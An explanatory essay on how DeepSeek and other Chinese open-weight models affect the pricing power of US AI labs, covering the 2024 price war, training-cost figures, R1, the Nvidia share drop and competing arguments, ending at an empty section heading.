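# DeepSeek, Chinese open-weight models and the pricing power of US AI labs

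## DeepSeek's rise, the 2024 price war and the Nvidia share drop

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, builds large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI in its trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. Outside investors showed little interest, mainly because DeepSeek had no business model, so High-Flyer funded it, and was still funding most of its work in 2026, according to The Wire China. Funding from a single patient owner lets a lab charge close to cost for longer than a lab that owes its investors a return.

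A trained language model is a file of billions of numbers called parameters or weights. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that the company publishes the weights and anyone with enough hardware may download and run them, though usually without the training data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep the weights of their leading models private. Customers can use these closed models only through the maker or its partners, often through an API, a paid service that lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. Sellers charge by the token, a fragment of text. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

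Because DeepSeek's model has open weights, other companies can download it, run it and sell access to it without having paid for the training. DeepSeek therefore can't charge much more than these hosts would. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Nobody else can undercut them by selling copies of their models, but cheap open models may still limit their pricing power, the ability to charge well above cost without losing many customers.

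### The price war of May 2024

Model prices were being debated in China eight months before American investors took up the subject. On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, a model with 236 billion parameters, and charged 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* compares the output price with the 120 yuan that Baidu, the search company, then charged for one of its best models. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview that Liang gave in July 2024, puts V2's price at about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

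Two design choices lowered V2's inference cost, the cost of running a trained model to answer requests. The first is mixture of experts. Much of the network is divided into many small sub-networks, the "experts", and a trained router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model does a fraction of the arithmetic that using the whole network would require. In DeepSeek's next model, V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and about one-eighteenth of the model is used for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). DeepSeek did not invent the idea, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces through Google's GShard of 2020 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral.

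DeepSeek's other choice, multi-head latent attention, reduces memory use. While a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token in the conversation, which takes up space on the chip and limits how many customers the chip can serve at once. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version of this record and reconstructs the rest when needed. According to ChinaTalk, this cuts memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount.

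Rivals followed within days. On 11 May the Chinese start-up Zhipu cut the price of its GLM-3-Turbo from 5 yuan to 1 yuan per million tokens. On 15 May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its top model, Doubao Pro, at 0.8 yuan. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reported ByteDance's claim that this was 99% below the industry average for business users. On 21 May Alibaba cut prices by up to 97%, taking its Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5. Hours later Baidu made two lighter models free for all business users, according to *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* (BusinessLIVE, 2024). The next day Tencent made the "lite" version of its Hunyuan model free and cut the prices of its stronger models by 50% to 88%, according to Baptista's *Tencent and iFlytek enter China's AI language model price war*. At least one company, the start-up 01.AI, stayed out and kept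 its newest model at 20 yuan.

Some of these price cuts reflected lower costs and others meant selling at a loss, though they looked much alike to customers. DeepSeek's own cut reflected lower costs. Liang described the price as a small margin above cost, and KrASIA reported that a busy server could earn High-Flyer a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of running the service) of more than 70%. Patel and colleagues doubted this in January 2025; they thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share. In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of service: $87,072 in chip rental against a theoretical $562,027 in revenue. That revenue assumes the full price of its most expensive model for every token, including the many that DeepSeek gave away through its free app, so the real margin was much lower. In none of these accounts was DeepSeek selling below its running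 costs.

Whether ByteDance sold below cost is disputed. Liang believed that the big firms had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were burning money on subsidies again, as China's internet companies had done before. TechNode's *ByteDance surprises AI rivals with ultra low cost Doubao model* (2024) reported that Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, credited the low price to the model's structure and to better scheduling of computing power. Jiemian News' *ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing* later cited unnamed sources who said that Doubao still made a positive gross margin after the cuts, and that the 2025 version's margin was 50%. Liang was guessing at a competitor's finances, and the sources may have had reasons to overstate the margins. But the sources were probably closer to the accounts, so ByteDance likely covered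 its running costs by early 2025, though it is less certain that it did in May 2024.

The free models lost money on every request. Wang and Wang (2024), in *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析*, an analysis from the Chinese think tank CCID, note that these were mainly lightweight models, which kept the losses down. The sellers hoped to earn the money back elsewhere, and Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) describes the cuts as a way to stimulate cloud sales. Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long by 97%. Its costs could not have fallen that much at once, so the model either had an enormous margin before the cut or lost money after it, and the price alone doesn't show which. Zhipu's accounts show a negative gross margin on its cloud-based models in the first half of 2025, a year into the price war.

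### V3 and the $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rates it comparable to the leading closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of standard tests. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China to comply with the export rules, and it has the computing power of the H100 but slower connections between chips.

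The cost that later made headlines is a simple multiplication. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and turning it into a usable assistant took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

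DeepSeek trained on its own cluster, so this figure is a notional rent for one successful run. The company stated in the same report that the sum excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. Part of V3's final training was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case a then-unreleased model from DeepSeek's own R1 series. The total does not include the work that went into that model.

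Patel and colleagues likened the headline figure of $5.576 million to quoting one part of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs over its history, about ninety times the headline figure. They put the capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. They believed it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100 and H800), some of which High-Flyer used for trading. These are an outside firm's inferences. DeepSeek itself has publicly acknowledged 10,000 of the older A100s and the cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained V3.

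The gap between $5.6 million and hundreds of millions is smaller than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. The first is roughly what the chip time would cost someone who already knew exactly how to train V3, while the second includes the cost of building a company that could work that out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered the V3 figure in line with the industry's trend of falling costs. A third-party host pays neither sum, since it gets the finished weights for free.

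### R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering and often goes back to correct earlier ones. OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, only the previous September.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The researchers describe a first version, R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem in maths or coding the model produced 16 attempts. A program checked the final answer, or ran the code against a set of tests, and assigned each attempt a reward r. Each attempt then received a score relative to the others in its group:

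A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training made attempts with a positive score more likely and attempts with a negative score less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Older methods need a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt should do. Comparing the attempts with one another removes the need for that network, saving memory and computation. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples to imitate during this training, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

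R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning again. Next, it trained the model on filtered answers mixed with ordinary writing tasks, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

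| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

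DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1's API from mainland China. R1 did about as well as o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was clearly worse at recalling facts. Patel and colleagues complained that DeepSeek had left out tests on which R1 did not lead, but the lower half of the table appears to include such tests. Their stronger point was that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month earlier and hardly anyone had noticed.

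Unlike Google, DeepSeek gave its model's weights away. It released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, and expressly allowed others to distil from R1's outputs. Liang's stated reasons for openness concerned talent and reputation more than sales. On its own API, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

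The January paper gave no cost for the reasoning training, and Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. *Nature* published a revised version in September 2025 that put the training at 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 is a partial figure, like V3's, because it leaves out preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on A100s. DeepSeek also acknowledged in the revised paper that the web pages in V3's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denied seeking them out. If those answers helped, V3 was cheap partly because OpenAI had paid for some of the work.

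### 27 January 2025

The stock market barely reacted in the first week after R1's release. Nvidia, whose chips train and run most leading models, closed on Friday 24 January slightly above its pre-release price. Over the weekend DeepSeek's free chatbot app climbed to the top of Apple's US download chart, and on Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, a record for a single day. Broadcom, another chip designer, fell by about as much. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 3.1% and the S&P 500 lost 1.5%. Constellation Energy and Vistra, power companies whose shares had risen on the expected electricity needs of data centres, each dropped by more than a fifth.

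DeepSeek had announced nothing technical that day to explain the drop. R1 had been out for a week and V3's cost figure for a month, but many more investors had now heard of them, and those investors lowered their expectations of future demand for chips. They reasoned that if 2,048 second-rate chips could produce a good model in two months, perhaps the American buyers had ordered far too many. Patel and colleagues objected that same week that cheaper models lead people to use more of them. They added that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips was already rising, and Nvidia's later sales supported their argument.

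None of this measured whether OpenAI or Anthropic could keep charging high prices. Neither company had publicly traded shares. Demand for chips can also move in the opposite direction from the pricing power of closed labs. If customers had switched from o1 to copies of R1 at third-party hosts, OpenAI would have lost its margin while Nvidia sold chips to the hosts.

### A ceiling on the closed price

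Suppose a buyer can have a job done by a closed model at price P, or by the nearest open alternative at price p. Let V be what the buyer would pay for the difference between them in quality, trust and service. The most that the closed lab can charge this buyer is then given by

P ≤ p + V

Above that, the buyer is better off switching. Quality means fewer mistakes, or success at jobs that the open model can't do. Trust includes who can see the buyer's data. Service includes speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief*, DeepSeek keeps the costs of its own API down by packing very many users' requests onto each chip, which makes everybody wait longer. A customer who needs quick replies would pay extra for a faster service even if the answers were identical. V differs from buyer to buyer and can be negative, as it can for a bank that wants to run the model on its own machines.

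A law firm that summarises documents might pay $2 per million tokens for an open model. A closed model makes fewer errors, which saves the firm $6 of staff time per million tokens, and the firm would pay another $1 for a supplier it trusts. The closed model's extra value, V, is therefore $7, and the closed lab can charge up to $9. If the open model's price halves, that ceiling falls to $8. If the price stays at $2 but the next open model closes half the quality gap, V falls to $4 and the ceiling to $6. Once open models are this cheap, improvements in their quality threaten a closed lab's pricing more than further price cuts do.

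Competition between closed labs can push P well below the ceiling, and a lab that can't cover its costs under the ceiling will lose money or leave the market. Per-token prices can also mislead in the inequality, because one model may use many more tokens than another on the same job. If o1 and R1 used about the same number, a customer who kept paying $60 per million output tokens for o1 in late January 2025, when R1 cost $2.19, must either have valued the difference between them at $57.81 or more per million tokens or not yet have looked into switching.

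## The case that open models take away pricing power

The most a closed lab can charge is p, the price of the nearest open alternative, plus V, the extra that a buyer will pay for the closed model. People who expect OpenAI and Anthropic to lose their pricing power think both will keep falling. Liang Wenfeng made much of this case in two interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves before R1 existed.

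### Liang in 2023 and 2024

In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), Liang said in May 2023 that neither big firms nor start-ups would easily build an overwhelming technical lead. Language models were based on published papers and code, so he expected both to have their own by the following year. DeepSeek planned to share most of its results publicly. Liang wanted even the makers of small apps to have cheap access to large models, and didn't want a few companies to monopolise the technology. He thought basic research was unprofitable and gave no business reason for doing it.

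In July 2024, after DeepSeek had set off the price war, Waves asked what moat the company would have, meaning what would keep rivals from competing away its profits, if it gave away inventions such as multi-head latent attention. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang answers that moats built on closed source are temporary when a technology is changing this fast. Others were catching up with OpenAI even though it had kept its models closed. He saw DeepSeek's lasting moat as its team, with its accumulated know-how and a culture that let it keep inventing. He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that publishing helped with hiring because technical people like to see others follow their work. He said DeepSeek would stay open, although OpenAI and Mistral had both moved from open to closed.

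Liang also said that although technology has no secrets, copying it takes time and money, a qualification that people who cite the interview tend to leave out. His example was Nvidia. Anyone could in theory replicate its chips, but a rival would have to build a team from nothing and then catch up with the next generation, so Nvidia's moat was still wide. By the same reasoning, a closed AI lab is protected for as long as it stays ahead, but it cannot keep charging a high price for the same level of ability year after year.

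The remark that publishing costs nothing was also truer of DeepSeek, which High-Flyer funded, than of most labs. OpenAI depends on selling access to its models and would have lost a lot of revenue by giving away the weights of its best one.

### The investor meeting of May 2026

In May 2026 Liang met investors online for almost four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, *Low profile, high AI ambition*). 李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, published by National Business Daily, that an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for its content. Speech-recognition software produced the circulating text, which contains obvious errors, so individual words and numbers in it deserve some caution.

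According to the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek would keep releasing its models, probably including the strongest ones, and that he saw no advantage in closing them. "Probably" makes this more a statement of intent than a promise, but Fan and Li (2026) separately reported, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that Liang had pledged in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open-source models.

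More broadly, Liang "absolutely" doesn't believe that model companies can take most of the profit from AI, in Momentum Works' translation. He said that too many of them are too close together, with only time and cost separating them. Those that control their costs well will earn a bit more than the others, but none will make windfall profits. He argued that a company aiming for 5% of global GDP will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until the takings can't keep a company alive. He gave OpenAI as an example of a company that had hoped for the large share.

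This is the textbook argument that competition drives prices towards cost, and it holds when buyers see the products as interchangeable. But Liang includes time among the differences between labs, and if one lab is ahead, it can charge for something nobody else sells until the others catch up. Whether that produces a windfall depends on how long the lead lasts and how much buyers care about it.

### The ten-month rule

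Liang also told investors how DeepSeek sets its API prices. Newly bought servers should pay for themselves in ten months. If the servers cost H, they must bring in H/10 a month, and over a working life of L months they bring in

revenue = (L / 10) × H

With a five-year life, L is 60 and the revenue is 6H. Servers that cost $1 million bring in $100,000 a month, so they cover their purchase price after ten months and bring in $6 million over five years. The price of a token is therefore about six times the hardware cost of producing it, leaving out electricity and staff. Liang spoke of six times "profit", but the profit is five times the cost. The multiple depends on how long the chips last. Liang gave Nvidia's chips five years and Huawei's three at most, and three years gives a multiple of only 3.6. He thought the industry's multiple might eventually drop to four or three.

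The rule explains why Liang wasn't afraid of third-party hosts. Suppose a million tokens cost DeepSeek $1 to produce and it charges $6. A less efficient host that spends $8 on the same tokens loses $2 if it matches that price. If DeepSeek charged $100 instead, that host could charge $50 and keep $42, and even a host with costs of $20 could undercut DeepSeek. An open lab can mark up its price only as far as its cost advantage over the hosts allows. Liang concluded that DeepSeek loses no income by being open when it charges six times its costs, but would lose a lot if it charged a hundred times its costs.

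All this depends on hosts' costs being more than six times DeepSeek's. Liang offered no measurement of them, but guessed that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs were several times his own. If "several" means three, a host can charge $5 and make money. In October 2026 DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). That ought to lower hosts' costs and narrow the gap on which the rule depends. It would also lower p for a buyer who refuses to send data to a Chinese company, since that buyer would pay a host's price for the nearest open alternative, not DeepSeek's.

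DeepSeek's accounts fit the rule fairly well. In the one-day figures it published in early 2025, theoretical revenue was about 6.5 times cost. The profit would have been 545% of cost, which headlines called a "545% margin". 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, relays a report that the API's gross margin was 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, which means revenue was 1 / (1 − 0.829), or about 5.8, times cost. The match is also a modest reason to think the transcript is genuine.

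Actual income in 2025 was far below the theoretical sum, as DeepSeek itself warned at the time, according to The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. The calculation counted free use, billed V3's tokens at R1's higher price and ignored a night-time discount for API customers. The gap can be estimated from The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. If $70.7 million was about ten times the revenue for all of 2025, DeepSeek took in roughly $7 million that year, or $19,000 a day, which is about 3% of the theoretical $562,027. DeepSeek did earn a markup on the tokens customers paid for, but those were a small share of the total.

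In May 2026 Liang told investors that demand barely responded to price in DeepSeek's range, so doubling the price would nearly double income, but that he chose not to do it. In August the company raised the price of a million output tokens from its flagship model, V4-Pro, from $0.87 to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at busy times, according to 张's report. If the old price was six times cost and the cost hadn't changed, the new prices were about 14 and 27 times cost. Chips had become more expensive, but 虎嗅 reports that Huawei's prices rose 20% to 50% over two months, which would not account for so large an increase.

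So an open lab can also have some pricing power, but hosts limit it. Hosts can serve V4-Pro too, so p need not rise when DeepSeek raises its own prices.

### Why Alibaba and others give weights away

One lab with an unusual founder would be a weak basis for a forecast about an industry. The case is stronger because other Chinese companies release weights for more ordinary reasons. Alibaba is the most important of them. Its Qwen family has long included both open and closed models:

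| Generation | Weights published | Available only as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | Seven sizes, up to 72 billion parameters | Turbo and Plus; Max from January 2025 |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | Eight sizes, up to 235 billion parameters | Max from September 2025 |
| Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | Several sizes, up to 397 billion parameters | Plus, a hosted version with extra features |
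| Qwen3.6 (April 2026) | Smaller models of 27 and 35 billion parameters | Plus and a preview of Max |

Alibaba can afford to give Qwen away because it rents out computers. In February 2025 it committed at least 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI hardware, and it needs customers to use those machines. A retailer that downloads Qwen for free still has to run it somewhere. If the retailer rents chips, storage and a database from Alibaba Cloud for $100,000 a year and Alibaba keeps a tenth of that as profit, the free model has brought in $10,000. The training cost is already spent, so the release pays as long as Alibaba would have earned less than $10,000 by selling the retailer access to a closed Qwen. But the retailer may rent from Amazon instead, and then Alibaba gains only a wider reputation.

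Reputation is also a motive for releasing open models. In Differentiated Understanding's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, Tiezhen Wang, who worked with Asian labs for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, says that researchers want their names on public work and are reluctant to join labs that hide it. Executives took longer to persuade, since they were spending tens of millions on a model and then giving it away. Before R1, many released a model only if it wasn't good enough to sell. They changed their minds when they realised that a middling closed model from a little-known lab has no chance in the market, while an open one at least gets noticed. Alibaba's Qwen largely replaced Meta's Llama as the model that researchers build on, which Wang regards as enormously valuable branding for Alibaba.

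The table also contains evidence against the case. Alibaba has repeatedly offered a Max model only through its own cloud, which it would have little reason to do if it were convinced that closed models can't command a premium.

Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, was spending tens of millions of yuan a year on adverts, Wang recalls, but the users they attracted soon left. It turned to open models because a top score among them was better publicity, and it could spend the advertising money on training.

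Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is the lab whose openness Liang told investors felt forced. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so its accounts are public. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* gives revenue of $142 million for the first half of 2026, nearly five times that of a year earlier. The API and cloud business brought in 86% of it, so customers will evidently pay for a convenient service even when the weights are free. Revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, the part of the business that free weights replace most directly, fell 55% to $10 million. Z.ai lost $308 million in the same six months, more than twice its revenue.

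### Western versions of the argument

Several Western figures drew similar conclusions from R1 within days. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on social media in January 2025 that people who saw R1 as China overtaking America were misreading it, and that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, wrote in his newsletter *The Batch* that month that open-weight models were turning AI models into a commodity, which benefited companies that build applications on them. Ng came closer to a claim about pricing. Both had something to gain from open models, since Meta was giving away Llama and Ng runs a fund that starts AI application companies.

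Sam Altman's admission deserves more weight because it went against his interests. OpenAI's chief executive wrote in a Reddit Q&A on 31 January 2025 that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He expected OpenAI to keep producing better models but with a smaller lead than in earlier years, which in the inequality means a smaller but still positive V.

In a keynote at the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that open models were about six months behind the frontier and that new ones were arriving all the time. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, and Huang drew no conclusion about prices. But if he was right, a closed lab had about six months to charge for each advance before a free equivalent appeared.

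### Whether free release can last

The obvious objection is that Chinese labs gave models away while they were small or someone else was paying, and will stop once they need profits. DeepSeek's finances make this a real concern. In 2023 Liang thought venture capitalists wanted returns too quickly to suit a research lab. In 2024 he had no plans to raise funds and said that money had never been the problem. Early in 2025 he was still turning investors away, partly because he feared they would interfere with the free release of models, according to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*.

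He changed his mind in the spring of 2026. The V4 technical report listed nearly 300 authors and marked ten of them as having already left, and 虎嗅 describes bigger companies outbidding DeepSeek for its staff. Employees held share options, but without outside investors the options had no market price. DeepSeek also wanted far more computing power than High-Flyer could easily pay for. The Information (2026) reports that he was also alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

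The first round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang. After the transcript leaked in July, he suspended talks on a second round, then quietly resumed them. That round closed on 22 October at about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027.

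These investors can't easily force Liang to close the models. Most of the outside money in the first round went into a partnership that he manages, with a five-year lock-up, and after that round he still controlled more than 75% of the company. But 张 reports that DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, about 23 times its revenue in the same period. Public shareholders will expect DeepSeek to close that gap.

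Other labs have already tightened their licence terms. Wang complains that hosts and chipmakers earn money from open models while the labs that trained them may get none of it. Moonshot responded with a licence that restricts commercial use, and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, followed with a stricter one.

Liang replies that openness and profit don't conflict at his prices, and the 82.9% margin supports him as far as the API goes. Another reply, which doesn't depend on Liang, is that labs that are behind have the strongest reason to publish, because a second-rate closed model earns almost nothing. If DeepSeek closed its models, the next open lab would gain the attention DeepSeek had given up. Free releases would end only if nearly all the capable labs stopped at about the same time, including Alibaba, which can earn the money back from its cloud. This seems to me a better argument than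 Liang's good intentions, but it only gives reason to expect open models of some kind. They may not stay close to the frontier, where training costs the most and the temptation to charge is greatest.

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the price of today's level of ability is unlikely to go back up. But a halt to new open releases could raise the ceiling on closed models' prices by increasing V. For example, the law firm's ceiling fell to $6 per million tokens when a better open model appeared. If the next closed model saves the firm another $5 of staff time per million tokens and no open model follows, the ceiling rises to $11, even though the old open model still costs $2.

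## The case that US closed labs keep pricing power

The most a closed lab can charge can also rise while open labs keep publishing models, as long as it releases its next model before they match its last one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made this argument within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares, and much of the case for the American labs still depends on it.

### The moving frontier

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that spending more on training produces a more capable model, and that every frontier lab keeps finding ways to reach the same ability for less money. In his example, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and a technique that doubles efficiency cuts that cost to $5 million. He guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year.

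He then placed V3 on this curve. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's", so a model of the same quality should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was worse than Sonnet, which he estimated was worth another factor of about two in training cost. V3 could therefore have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet without beating the trend. Since V3 cost $5.576 million, it beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of US models 7 to 10 months older for a good deal less money, though the cost ratio was nowhere near what people were quoting.

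He argued that labs spend these savings on training smarter models instead of keeping them as profit, because a smarter model is worth so much. In the inequality P ≤ p + V, the open price p of last year's ability keeps falling, but by then the closed lab is selling a more capable model, so V has recovered.

Amodei had an obvious interest in the argument, since he was comparing a rival's model with his own company's and calling for tighter controls on chip exports to his Chinese competitors. He also chose the factor of two himself and didn't publish Sonnet's exact cost. The essay isn't mainly about pricing, though in it he called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership greatly overstated.

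The best reply uses his own figures. Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much through the API. That price drop did not require an open model, and a lab that stops improving its models will be hurt by the next one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI, wrote in June 2026 that labs have only a "few post-release months" before competition emerges and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026).

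Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until an open equivalent appears, and little after that. A seven-month lead brings in $1.4 billion, which covers the cost of training, but a four-month lead brings in only $800 million. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that more progress now fits into each month, so a shorter lead may still mean a large difference in quality.

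One of Amodei's predictions has held up poorly. He thought several companies could match OpenAI's reasoning models only because this kind of training was new and still cheap, and he expected this to "rapidly cease to be true". In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, ranked the model behind only the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

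### Growing demand

On 27 January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that as AI became more efficient its use would soar, "turning it into a commodity we just can't get enough of" (Fortune, 2025). The British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Analysts at Bank of America made much the same argument as Nadella to clients on 28 January.

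A price cut raises revenue only if use grows enough to more than offset it. If the price halves, use must more than double. Profit is harder to protect. Suppose a lab sells 100 million tokens at $10 per million, and they cost $4 per million to produce. Its revenue is $1,000 and its profit is $600. If competition then halves the price and use triples, revenue rises to $1,500 but profit falls to $300. Profit rises only if the running cost also falls enough. At $2 per million tokens, it would be $900. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* makes the related point that labs can sell enormous volumes of tokens and still have their margins shrink.

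The Jevons argument is a good one for cloud companies and chipmakers but much weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic. Nadella himself used the word "commodity", and a seller of commodities has no pricing power. Microsoft rents out computing power, so it gains from heavier use of almost any model.

Liang told investors that demand barely responds to price at DeepSeek's level because everyone could already afford the model, according to the transcript that 虎嗅 published. This counts against Nadella's argument without refuting it, since demand may respond strongly at $30 per million tokens and hardly at all at $1. But competition from open models pushes closed labs towards the low end of that range, where, if Liang is right, extra volume would no longer make up for the lower price. He gave no figures, and he was describing customers' short-run reactions. Over several years, cheap tokens may lead to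 uses that nobody has built yet.

### Computing power

Liang's account of his own company is some of the better evidence for the American side. According to 虎嗅's summary of the transcript, he put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, an order of magnitude below the leading American labs. In January 2025 Amodei had guessed that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of them, and he expected the gap to grow. He relied on the outside estimate of 50,000 chips, which included weaker ones, so comparing the two figures doesn't reliably show how much the gap has changed.

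Fewer chips mean fewer experiments, and Liang thought this explained even the gap in talent. American labs also had a head start in paying experts to write and label training data. In the translation by The Low Down, Momentum Works' newsletter, he says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that Chinese labs could handle the data problem fairly well within a year. Estimates of the resulting lag vary. Lambert put K3 three to five months behind, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz cites, put it about eight months behind.

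A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a lab can serve. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. US hosts also face a hardware constraint, since the Nvidia cluster needed to run the most capable version of K3 costs several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026).

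In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026), Ben Thompson argues that OpenAI and Anthropic charge far more than they would if they had enough chips to meet demand, and that Chinese models look cheap only by comparison. The Chinese model K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Thompson notes that K3 reportedly needs significantly more output tokens for the same job. If it needs twice as many, the output costs the same as Sol's.

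He expects many kinds of AI work to become commodities anyway, with profits going to whoever has the lowest costs. If three suppliers can each make 10 units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20, the price settles at about $20. The lowest-cost supplier then earns $10 on every unit, the next earns $5, and the third earns nothing. Thompson believes OpenAI and Anthropic are among the lowest-cost suppliers of frontier-quality work, partly because they use their best models to cut their own running costs. Liang believes Chinese labs have the structural cost advantage, and neither published the figures that would settle the question.

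If Thompson is right, the American labs will make good money, but this isn't pricing power in the sense of the inequality, because a low-cost supplier in his example can't raise its price without losing customers to the others. He accepts that the premium from scarce chips should also shrink as more chips arrive. His better argument for lasting pricing power is that programmers tend to stay with the coding tool they started with, whether Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. That habit adds to V even when the underlying models are equally good.

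### Distillation

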